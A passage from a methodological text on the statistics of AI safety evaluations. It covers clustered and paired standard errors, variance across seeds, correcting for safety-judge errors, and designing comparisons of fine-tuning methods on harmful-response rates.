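| Test | What the questions in a group share | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RACE-H | A reading passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | The same problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
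| DROP | A reading passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models play strategic games, found an even larger effect. Many of its trials shared a prompt and a game, and intervals that accounted for this had a median width 4.1 times that of the Wilson intervals.

The clustered formula becomes unreliable when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that the formula still gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. Anglin found that accurate intervals need two adjustments, one for the effective number of texts and one for the number of groups. The second replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution. This multiplier is 2.02 with 44 categories, which makes little difference,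 but 2.78 with five.

### Whether categories are a sample or a fixed list

The clustered standard error treats the 44 categories as a random sample from a larger population of harms. One can reasonably object that SORRY-Bench chose them to cover the field rather than drawing them at random, and that a repeat of the test would use new prompts in the same 44 categories. On this view, differences between categories are part of what the test measures, and sampling error comes only from the choice of ten prompts within each category. In the example with 13 affected categories, the standard error is then 1.0 points, slightly less than the simple formula gives and about half the clustered figure.

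One reason to treat the 44 categories as a sample is that other designers divide harm differently. BeaverTails, another public set, has 14 categories, and real users' requests follow neither list. A method that keeps a model refusing requests in these 44 categories might do worse on a kind of harm that the 44-category list omits or combines with others.

Bowyer and colleagues offer a third approach, analyzing each sub-task separately, because they argue that results from different sub-tasks do not come from one distribution. With ten prompts per category, the estimates are very imprecise, since one harmful response in ten gives a Wilson interval of 1.8% to 40.4%.

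The fixed-list calculation is correct for a claim about the average rate over these particular 44 categories. Papers on fine-tuning methods usually make the broader claim that a method keeps models safe in general, and the clustered standard error suits that claim better. The two can differ by a factor of two, so a paper should state which one it used.

### Wilson and clustered intervals in a published comparison

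*ShallowDefend* trains a model to commit to a safety decision before it replies, and tests it on five sets of multi-turn attack dialogues, each containing between 500 and 1,400. The paper gives a Wilson interval for the share of safe responses on each set. For the average over the five sets, it uses a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of dialogues about the same harmful behaviour.

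On Qwen3-8B, one version of the method averaged 93.4% safe responses (±0.9 points), and the best rival averaged 85.7% (±1.2). That gap is far larger than the sampling error. On the hardest set, attacks written by people, the same version scored 75.2% and another rival scored 70.9%, with margins of nearly 4 points each. *ShallowDefend* rightly treats this second gap as unresolved.

The other version of the paper's method averaged 87.6%, plus or minus 1.1, compared with 85.7%. The paper calls the two methods comparable because this lead was small and the intervals on the separate sets overlapped. That is too cautious, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. If the two averages are treated as independent, the gap is 1.9 points with a margin of about 1.6, so the interval excludes zero. A comparison dialogue by dialogue would probably give a narrower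 margin.

The Wilson intervals for the separate sets don't account for clustering. The 516 AdvBench dialogues appear to be five kinds of attack on about 104 harmful requests. If all five attacks on a request always succeeded or failed together, the set would give only as much information as about 104 independent dialogues, and its intervals should be more than twice as wide.

The published figures suggest that clustering was much weaker than that. If every dialogue is treated as independent, combining the best rival's five Wilson margins gives a margin of 1.2 points for the average, the same as the clustered bootstrap. With a correlation of 0.5 between attacks on the same request in AdvBench and HarmBench, the margin would have been about 1.5 points. Shared material does not always make outcomes strongly correlated, so clustering has to be measured in each test.

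### The choice of test set

Confidence intervals don't account for the choice of safety test set. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same models with the same judge on four sets of prompts: SORRY-Bench, 700 general prompts from BeaverTails, another 500 BeaverTails prompts chosen for clearly harmful intent, and 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful-response rate well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on the 500 clearly harmful prompts.

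Some of this reversal could be chance, because at rates near 5% a score on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. But the two sets also measure different things, so adding similar prompts to SORRY-Bench would make its rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the BeaverTails rate.

Combining the sets doesn't solve the problem either. Pooling all 1,840 prompts gives a narrow interval, but BeaverTails gets 65% of the weight in the pooled average only because it supplied the most prompts. A team could treat the four sets as a sample of possible test sets, but four are too few to estimate how much such sets vary. It is more informative to report each set separately and to claim a general improvement in safety only if the sets agree.

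*Not the Same Protector* (2026) used only one written scenario, with 30 responses per condition, and warns that its Wilson intervals do not support conclusions about other scenarios.

### Small skill tests

The same formulas apply to accuracy, and some skill tests are smaller than the safety sets. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 15-question mathematics competition, on which the normal approximation again produced intervals of zero width. A model that answers all 15 correctly has a Wilson interval of 80% to 100%.

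Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured skill on 389 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science test. Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.6% after ordinary LoRA training, with a Wilson interval of 81.8% to 88.7%. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint scored 82.8%, with an interval of 78.7% to 86.2%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap is 2.8 points with a margin of error of 5.1, so we can't conclude that SafeLoRA reduced accuracy. The safety gain is much clearer. The harmful-response rate on the 1,840 prompts fell from 6.5% to 1.8%, a drop of 4.8 points when calculated from the unrounded rates, with a margin of error of 1.3.

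In the school mathematics results described earlier, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint scored 18 points lower in accuracy than the most accurate one, with a margin of error of 3.7 points on 1,319 questions. Its harmful-response rate was only 0.7 points lower, with a margin of error of 1.1 points, so a developer who chose it would have accepted a large, clear loss of accuracy for a safety gain that could be zero.

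## Errors from sampled responses and from the judge

The intervals in the last section already account for random variation in sampling responses, because each prompt contributed one response to the rate. But they also assume that every label is correct, which is a bigger problem because a judge's mistakes can more than double a low measured rate of harmful responses.

### Why a model refuses once and complies the next time

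A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token a score, and the software picks each token with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal 80% of the time and with "Sure" 20% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the 4 to 1 odds of a refusal become 16 to 1, and "Sure" appears only 6% of the time. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the model refuses. The opening matters a lot because the model continues the response from there.

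Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that setting the temperature to 0 hides this uncertainty without removing it. A request that the model is 51% likely to refuse then looks the same as one it is 99% likely to refuse.

A model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen ran each prompt five times at that setting. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The differences probably come from tiny rounding errors in the graphics chips, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

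### Repeated tests of one model

Larsen used 876 harmful prompts from two public sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four models answered each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. The seeds affected only the choice of words, and no model was retrained. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five responses did not all get the same label.

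| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% | 19.4% |

The harmful-response rate can be less uncertain than a flip rate of 19.4% suggests, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel and many were between refusal and partial compliance. Over all 20 responses per prompt, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Flips were concentrated in certain topics. On Llama, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyright were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

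Fraser and colleagues measured the effect on the rate itself by testing the same fine-tuned model five times at temperature 0.7. The scores generally varied more than those of the original model, enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on which test they ran. A likely reason is that fine-tuning turns firm refusals into borderline ones. A prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time adds almost no variation between tests, while one that it refuses half the time adds the most. Larsen's data fit this explanation, because in all four models the prompts that drew more compliance were also less stable.

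A team can measure this noise with a null test, which compares two independent sets of responses from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any gap comes from the sampling or the judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used null tests on two small models and found that most of the noise came from variation in the models' responses rather than the judge. But a null test can't reveal a judge that is consistently wrong, since the same mistakes affect both sets.

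### More responses or more prompts

In the earlier example, a model gave 26 harmful responses to 440 prompts. Suppose it always complies with 6 of the prompts, complies half the time with another 40, and always refuses the remaining 394. It would then give 26 harmful responses on average. The 40 borderline prompts would produce all the variation between repeated tests, and the harmful response rate would have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

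| Test | Total responses | Standard error for harmful requests in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 440 prompts, 1 response each | 440 | 1.12 points |
| 440 prompts, 5 responses each | 2,200 | 0.92 points |
| 440 prompts, unlimited responses | Unlimited | 0.86 points |
| 2,200 prompts, 1 response each | 2,200 | 0.50 points |

Sampling more responses to each prompt reduces only the sampling error. It doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompts, the judge's consistent mistakes or the variation between training runs. Adding new prompts of the same quality is therefore usually better than repeating old ones. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Messing found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and, once those ran out, for different wordings.

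Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, partly because a single Llama response at temperature 1 matched the majority label of five responses for only 90.3% of prompts. The majority label is useful for finding out which prompts a model fails, but a team measuring the rate of harmful responses should average the labels for each prompt instead. If two responses in five are harmful, a majority vote records the prompt as safe, although 40% of the people who send it would get a harmful response.

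### The judge's two error rates

Judges' labels are slightly random too. Larsen looked at prompts for which a model had produced exactly the same text five times. The judge still gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5.

Consistent differences between judges matter more. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of these two models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses, but Claude labelled 8.3% of the responses as full compliance, about one and a half times Llama's 5.6%.

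A judge can miss a harmful response or flag a safe one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two errors combine. In terms of harmful responses, their formula is:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it flags. To estimate these rates, a team needs responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

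*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such an audit of Llama Guard 3 on 513 responses. Many fine-tuning papers use this safety classifier from Meta as their judge.

| | People: harmful | People: safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard: harmful | 175 | 30 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 20 | 288 |

Llama Guard flagged 175 of 195 harmful responses, a detection rate of 89.7%, and 30 of 318 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 9.4%. If 5% of a model's responses are truly harmful, the judge will flag 4.5% of all responses correctly and another 9.0% wrongly. The observed harmful rate is therefore 13.4%, and two out of three flagged responses are harmless.

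| True rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed rate | 9.4% | 13.4% | 17.5% | 25.5% | 49.6% | 73.7% |

The judge's errors also shrink the differences between models. The observed difference is only 0.80 times the true difference, where 0.80 is the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. A true gap of 10 points between two models will appear as 8 points.

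### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the invented example, checkpoint A3 had an observed rate of 18% on 300 prompts. Correcting for the error rates from the audit lowers this to 10.7%. The same correction lowers B3's rate from 12% to 3.2%.

The correction widens the interval for two reasons. Dividing by 0.80 stretches the sampling error by a quarter, and the error rates are themselves estimates from a few hundred responses. Lee and colleagues combine both in this standard error, where p is the observed rate, n the number of prompts, θ the corrected rate, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of harmful and safe responses in the audit:

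standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + θ²d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀) / (d − f)

For A3 the standard error rises from 2.2 to 3.3 points. The 95% interval, with a small adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, runs from about 4% to 17%. Even with unlimited prompts, the margin would be about 3.6 points either way, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. To narrow the margin, people would have to label more safe responses.

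The gap between A3 and B3 grows from 6 points to 7.5, and its interval from 0.3–11.7 points to about 0.4–14.6. The evidence that the checkpoints differ is just as strong as before, because the gap and its margin of error grew by about the same factor. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same for both models. This holds for false alarms, which add equally to models with similar rates, but the observed gap is still a fifth smaller than the true gap.

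### Testing against a safety limit

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. It converts the limit into the failure rate the judge would report for a model at that limit, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in both the test and the audit.

Based on the Llama Guard audit, a 10% limit on the true rate of harmful responses corresponds to a 17.5% limit on the rate the judge flags. On 440 prompts at the usual 5% significance level, a margin of 3.9 points below that limit reduces the risk of approving a model that is over it. The model therefore passes only if the judge flags at most 59 responses, and it would need a true rate of about 5% to have an even chance of passing.

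Feng and colleagues also work out when the judge is worth using, and at low rates of harmful responses it often isn't. Suppose people label 513 randomly chosen responses from a model with a true rate of 5%. Counting the harmful ones gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. If the team instead uses those labels to correct a judge with Llama Guard's error rates, the standard error is 1.6 points, even with unlimited judged responses. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both harmful and safe responses, the condition that Lee and colleagues derive favours the corrected judge only at true rates between 17% and 83%.

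A team comparing many models could use fewer labels by reusing one audit for all of them, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

### When the judge errs more on one method

The correction does not require the audit and the test to have the same share of harmful responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) favours a different method but confirms this advantage. When the shares differed, the correction's average error stayed below 0.7 points, while the favoured method was off by as much as 14 points. However, the judge's detection and false-alarm rates must be the same in the audit and the test.

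Published results show that the judge's error rates can vary greatly between sets of responses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used Llama Guard 3 in their ARC experiments, where it flagged only 1.8% of responses from the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B. With a false-alarm rate of 9.4%, it would have flagged at least 9%, so its false-alarm rate on those responses must have been below 2%. Clear refusals are probably easier to label than the responses in Zeng and colleagues' audit, of which people judged 38% harmful. The corrected rates of 10.7% and 3.2% above are therefore reliable only to the extent that the team's own responses resemble those in the audit.

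If the judge's error rates differ between methods, equally safe methods can appear to differ in safety. Suppose methods A and B both produce harmful responses 5% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 9.4% of A's safe responses and 4.4% of B's. The observed rates are then 13.4% and 8.7%. Correcting both with A's error rates increases the false gap from 4.8 points to 6.0.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case on biology questions. One judge's rate of marking correct answers as correct exceeded its rate of marking wrong answers as correct by 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B but by 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B. Applying the same correction to both models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence. In simulations with a poor judge and a large difference in its error rates, scores with the shared correction were more biased than uncorrected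 scores.

Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This takes many labels. With 318 safe responses per method and a false-alarm rate near 9%, the difference between two false-alarm rates has a margin of about 4.5 points, which is as large as many published gaps between methods.

A more direct approach is to have people label a random sample of each method's own responses. Suppose the judge flags 18% of a method's 300 responses. People then label 100 of those responses and find 12 harmful, while the judge flagged 19 of the same 100. The judge overcounted by 7 percentage points on that sample, so the corrected estimate of the method's harmful response rate is 11%. This calculation is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, and it does not assume that the judge has the same error rates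 for both methods. In Fiedler's simulations, intervals from a refined version stayed close to 95% coverage even when the judge's error rates differed between models.

### One-letter responses

Fine-tuning can change how often the judge is wrong, as it did with the single-letter responses mentioned earlier, which came from training on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same problem with BoolQ, a reading test with true-or-false answers. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on BoolQ responded "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled the response unsafe.

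Such errors could greatly affect comparisons of methods. Llama Guard flagged 48.7% of responses from Qwen-3-4B after ordinary LoRA training on ARC, but only 4.5% after the safest version of SafeLoRA. SafeLoRA also kept responses more coherent on this task, so some of the 44-point gap probably reflects labelling errors on incoherent text. If most of the LoRA model's responses were single letters, as in a checkpoint that Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined, its true harmful-response rate could be close to zero.

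Correcting both rates with the audit would not help, because it would widen the gap. The 48.7% would become 48.9%, and the 4.5% would become negative, which a team would report as zero.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to another language model, here the small model GPT-2. For Qwen-3-4B, checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmful-response rates. High perplexity can mean that the labels are wrong, but someone has to read the responses to find the correct ones. A one-letter response doesn't show that a model is safe either. The model may have lost the ability to write a harmful answer but could still choose a harmful option in a multiple-choice question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety prompts for such models in the format of the fine-tuning task.

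### Refusal and harmfulness judges

Some judges disagree because they measure different things. A refusal judge measures whether the model did what the user requested, while a harmfulness judge measures whether the response is unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models fine-tuned on Alpaca with the SORRY-Bench judge for refusal and Llama Guard for harmfulness. These models wrote ordinary prose, so incoherence was less of a problem.

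The refusal judge generally gave the higher rate for all four models, because a response can answer a harmful request without being harmful. In one example Fraser and colleagues found, a fine-tuned Llama model fulfilled a request for hate speech with essentially harmless text.

The choice of judge can also reverse a trend. In several of the Llama-3.2-1B experiments, the harmfulness rate from Llama Guard fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the compliance rate from the SORRY-Bench judge rose. A paper using only Llama Guard could report that longer training restores safety, and one using only the SORRY-Bench judge could report that it does more damage. Human labels can show which conclusion is right only if the labellers use the same definition of harm as the paper's claim.

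### How much the choice of judge adds to the error

Messing had three judge models score 141 responses from AILuminate, a public benchmark for AI safety, with five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, disagreements between judges about particular responses for another 17%, and repeats for less than 0.5%.

In this experiment and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for the choice of judge and instructions. More data can make the usual intervals worse, because they shrink around one judge's verdict. In a simulation with chatbot comparisons, nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained the average across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons.

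On the safety data, using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. Running every combination with all eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

These figures apply to the score of a single system, and a comparison of two methods may need smaller ones. If one judge is stricter than another with both methods, most of that difference cancels when one method's score is subtracted from the other's. The choice of judge matters more when judges disagree about how far apart the methods are, but Messing's analysis does not measure that disagreement separately. A team can check for it by calculating the gap under each judge.

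Even if the gap stays the same, the judges could be making the same mistake. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, a DeepSeek model agreed with Llama Guard on 468 of the 513 responses, while people agreed with it on 463.

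## Designing a fair comparison of two methods

Training seeds, prompts and sampled responses all add noise to the measured gap between two methods. How much each adds depends on the design of the experiment, which a team can choose before training.

### The variance of the gap

Suppose a team trains each method with r seeds, scores every run on the same n prompts and samples k responses to each prompt. The difference between the two average harmful-response rates then has this variance:

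variance = 2R/r + G/n + 2I/(rn) + 2W/(rnk)

Its square root is the standard error of the gap. The table explains the four terms and gives invented but plausible values, in squared percentage points, for two methods with harmful-response rates near 15%.

| Term | Source of the variation | Example value | What shrinks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2R/r | Some seeds give safer models than others | R = 9 | More seeds |
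| G/n | Some prompts favour one method over the other | G = 200 | More prompts |
| 2I/(rn) | A particular run is unusually weak on particular prompts | I = 20 | More seeds or prompts |
| 2W/(rnk) | The model picks its words partly at random | W = 500 | More seeds, prompts or responses |

Prompts that are hard for both methods raise both rates equally, so they cancel out of the gap. The first term doesn't include n because, as Wang points out, a training seed affects the answers to all questions together. Random sampling affects each answer separately, so its effect averages out over a long test. If the prompts fail in groups, n should be the effective number of independent prompts. The formula doesn't account for the judge's consistent mistakes.

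The interaction I is probably small, because the failures of models with different post-training seeds matched closely in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. But it isn't zero. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that two models trained on the same 2,000 examples with different seeds had the same 3.9% error rate but disagreed on 17 of 1,000 test items.

With one seed per method, 300 prompts and one response per prompt, the four terms are 18, 0.7, 0.1 and 3.3, and the standard error is 4.7 points. Using 3,000 prompts lowers it only to 4.3, while using five seeds with the original 300 prompts lowers it to 2.2.

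### How many seeds

An R of 9 means a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, which is near the upper end of the measured spreads. If two methods are equally safe on average, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. In 95% of cases the two runs will differ by up to about 8 points (1.96 × 4.2), however many prompts the team uses.

Five seeds per method reduce the standard error to 3 × √(2/5), or 1.9 points. If the team knew the standard deviation between runs, a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or 3.7 points, would be significant. But the team has to estimate the standard deviation from the same ten runs, so it must use 2.31 instead of 1.96, from the t-distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold to about 4.4 points.

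| Seeds per method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap | True gap that 80% of experiments would detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.0 points | 12.9 points | 17.0 points |
| 3 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

These figures assume unlimited prompts, so real experiments do slightly worse. The last column is larger than the third because a true gap exactly at the threshold produces a significant result only about half the time.

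In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how adding seeds affects confidence intervals in a field where training takes little compute. Simulated robots learn to earn reward while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. The researchers trained eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final scores. The average margin of error was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. After that it shrank slowly, and on the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful behaviour.

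On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar scores, while the next 17 varied more. A researcher could not have detected this from the three-seed interval alone. Such underestimates of the spread are common with few runs. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation calculated from three runs is less than half the true value 22% of the time. With five runs, this happens 9% of the time.

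The robots are very different from language models, so the percentages don't apply to refusals. But seeds can mislead in the same way in fine-tuning. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, a model's error rate with one seed fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew, which looked like a benefit of more data. With three new seeds, the average error rate was about 4% at every size.

### Comparing responses to the same prompts

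The formula assumes that both methods face the same prompts. To benefit from this, the team has to compare the responses prompt by prompt. In the invented example, checkpoint A3 gave 54 harmful responses to 300 prompts and B3 gave 36. Suppose they overlap like this:

| | B3 harmful | B3 safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A3 harmful | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| A3 safe | 9 | 237 | 246 |
| Total | 36 | 264 | 300 |

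McNemar's test uses only the 36 prompts on which the checkpoints disagree. If the two were equally safe, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 27 to 9 would occur by chance 0.4% of the time. An unpaired test, which compares only the total number of failures for each checkpoint, gives 4%.

Pairing also narrows the confidence interval. If only A3 was harmful on b of the n prompts and only B3 was harmful on c of them, the paired standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here it is 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 unpaired, so the interval for the 6-point gap shrinks from 0.3–11.7 points to 2.1–9.9.

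Wang measured how much pairing helps on tests of skill. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points for significance. Pairing the answers lowers this to 8 points, as does averaging many answers per problem without pairing. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. In many tests, Wang also found that the paired standard error of a gap was close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, so the ordinary one can be used for a quick check on published results that do not include paired data. The example fits this pattern, since A3's own standard error is 2.2 points.

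Wang's data cover only correct and incorrect answers, and nobody has shown that the gains are the same for refusals. They could be larger when two methods start from the same base model, because the resulting models probably fail on many of the same prompts.

Pairing results by prompt does not account for variation between training seeds. McNemar's test gives stronger evidence that checkpoint B3 is safer than checkpoint A3, but the four extra seeds in the example still show almost no difference between the methods. A team also cannot pool five runs of 300 prompts into one McNemar's test with 1,500 pairs, because the test would treat repeated failures on the same prompt as independent.

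A team can also pair the runs themselves if they are meaningfully related. Sellam and colleagues recommend this when both methods start from the same set of several pretrained checkpoints. Using the same seed number for both methods relates the runs much more weakly. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes that matching seed numbers avoids comparing arbitrary sets of seeds but does not make the runs identical, because the training differs.

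### Fixing the claim and running a pilot

Before training, the team should write down whether its claim is about two methods or only two checkpoints, since a claim about methods requires repeated training runs. The team should also specify whether the claim covers only the listed prompts or harmful requests in general, and whether B has to be safer or just no less safe.

The next step is to choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a difference of 1 percentage point means 100 more harmful responses, and the developer has to decide whether avoiding them justifies the drawbacks of the safer method. An experiment's ability to detect a difference of a given size is not a reason to choose that size.

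The team then estimates the variances in a pilot, training a few runs of each method at one setting and testing them on the planned prompts. The spread of the run scores gives the seed variance plus the smaller contributions from I and W. The prompt-to-prompt variation in the gap, averaged over runs, estimates G, though with few runs or responses this estimate also includes some of the noise from them.

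Estimates of how many runs a comparison needs can be badly wrong when they come from a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, used four published runs, two for each of two methods, to estimate how many a more conclusive comparison would need. They estimated 12 per method, but because the variance was uncertain, the 95% interval ran from 4 to 3,542.

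They suggest planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate. In the invented example, the ten runs at setting 3 give a standard deviation of 2.5 points, with a one-sided 80% upper limit of 3.4. Detecting a 3-point gap with 80% probability would take 13 runs per method if the standard deviation is 2.5 points and 21 if it is 3.4.

### Choosing the number of prompts

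A power calculation works out how large a test must be to have a good chance of detecting a given difference. Suppose one checkpoint's true rate is 5% and another's is 8%, and the team wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. For an unpaired comparison, the number of prompts per checkpoint is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket adds the variances of a single response from each checkpoint, and the divisor is the squared difference.

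In a paired comparison, the variance of the prompt-by-prompt difference replaces the second bracket. If both checkpoints fail on 3% of prompts, only the first fails on 2% and only the second fails on 5%, the variance is 0.07 − 0.03², or 0.0691, and the team needs about 600 prompts. With the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench, the team would have a 67% chance of detecting the difference with pairing and a 44% chance without it.

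Miller uses the same kind of formula to suggest that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. The worked example behind that advice mistakenly uses a paired variance of 1/9. Two scores with a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5 have a paired variance of 1/12, which lowers the requirement from 969 questions to about 730. The advice is still sensible for safety tests, where teams often want to detect differences smaller than 3 points.

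None of these calculations includes seed variance. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the team would need about 17 runs per method, even with unlimited prompts, to show that the methods differ by 3 points and not just two checkpoints. If the standard deviation is 1 point, four runs per method are enough.

Even large models can need many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between seeds when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that it tested. With that much variation, researchers need about 17 runs per method to have a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

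### Analysing runs and prompts together

The simplest analysis averages the scores within each run and compares the two methods' run averages with a t-test. Welch's version of the test also works when one method's results vary more from run to run than the other's. For the ten runs in the invented example, it gives a gap of 1 point with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 4.7.

This interval applies to the 300 prompts in the test. Knopov and Shvai show that when all runs share one test set, the spread between runs already includes the I and W terms. It does not include G, because the prompts that favour one method are the same in every run. Allowing for the choice of prompts, with the example value for G, raises the standard error from 1.6 to 1.8 points.

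A two-level bootstrap includes both kinds of variation:

1. Draw as many runs of method A as there were in the experiment, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for method B.
2. Draw n prompts with replacement, and use the same draw for every run of both methods.
3. Calculate the gap between the two average rates.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

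If prompts come in categories that the team treats as a sample, step 2 should draw whole categories.

Sellam and colleagues used their version, the Multi-Bootstrap, to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 models for each and a test covering 60 occupations. When they resampled only the models, the difference had a p-value of 0.005. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. A study that repeated training but ignored the noise from the small test set would have reported strong evidence for a difference that could easily be chance.

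With very few runs, the bootstrap underestimates the variance between runs. For r runs, its estimate averages (r − 1)/r of the true value, which is half with two runs and four-fifths with five. Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons of image-recognition methods in which seeds caused most of the variation. Intervals that resampled only the test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time, however many runs there were. Two-level intervals, which resampled both runs and test items, contained it 84% of the time with two runs and 94% to 95% with five to eight.

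When item scores were more strongly correlated across runs, the coverage of the two-level intervals fell to 73% with two runs and was only 90% with five. Fine-tuned versions of one model may well resemble this case, since they tend to fail the same prompts. With five or fewer runs, it is safer to add G/n to the variance from the t-test and keep the t multiplier.

A mixed-effects model is the main alternative. It models the log-odds of a harmful response as a fixed effect of the method plus random effects for the run, the prompt and their interactions. It handles unequal numbers of responses well, and it estimates every variance in the formula, which helps in planning the next experiment. But with few runs it can estimate the variance between them as zero, which makes the interval too narrow. The team also has to convert the result from log-odds into percentage points.

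Tests that use only the order of the scores need more runs than many papers have. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two versions of a model three times each and compared them with a rank test. Every run of one version beat every run of the other, but with three runs per version this test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. Welch's t-test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008 on the same data, but it relies on roughly normal scores, and three runs are too few to check that. With four runs per method, the smallest possible p-value for the rank test is 0.03. For paired runs, a sign test needs at least six pairs to give a p-value below 0.05.

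### When the difference is not significant

Papers often report that a method improves skill with no significant loss of safety. With two runs per method and a standard deviation of 3 points, an experiment would usually fail to detect even a 10-point loss, so a non-significant result is not evidence that the methods are equally safe.

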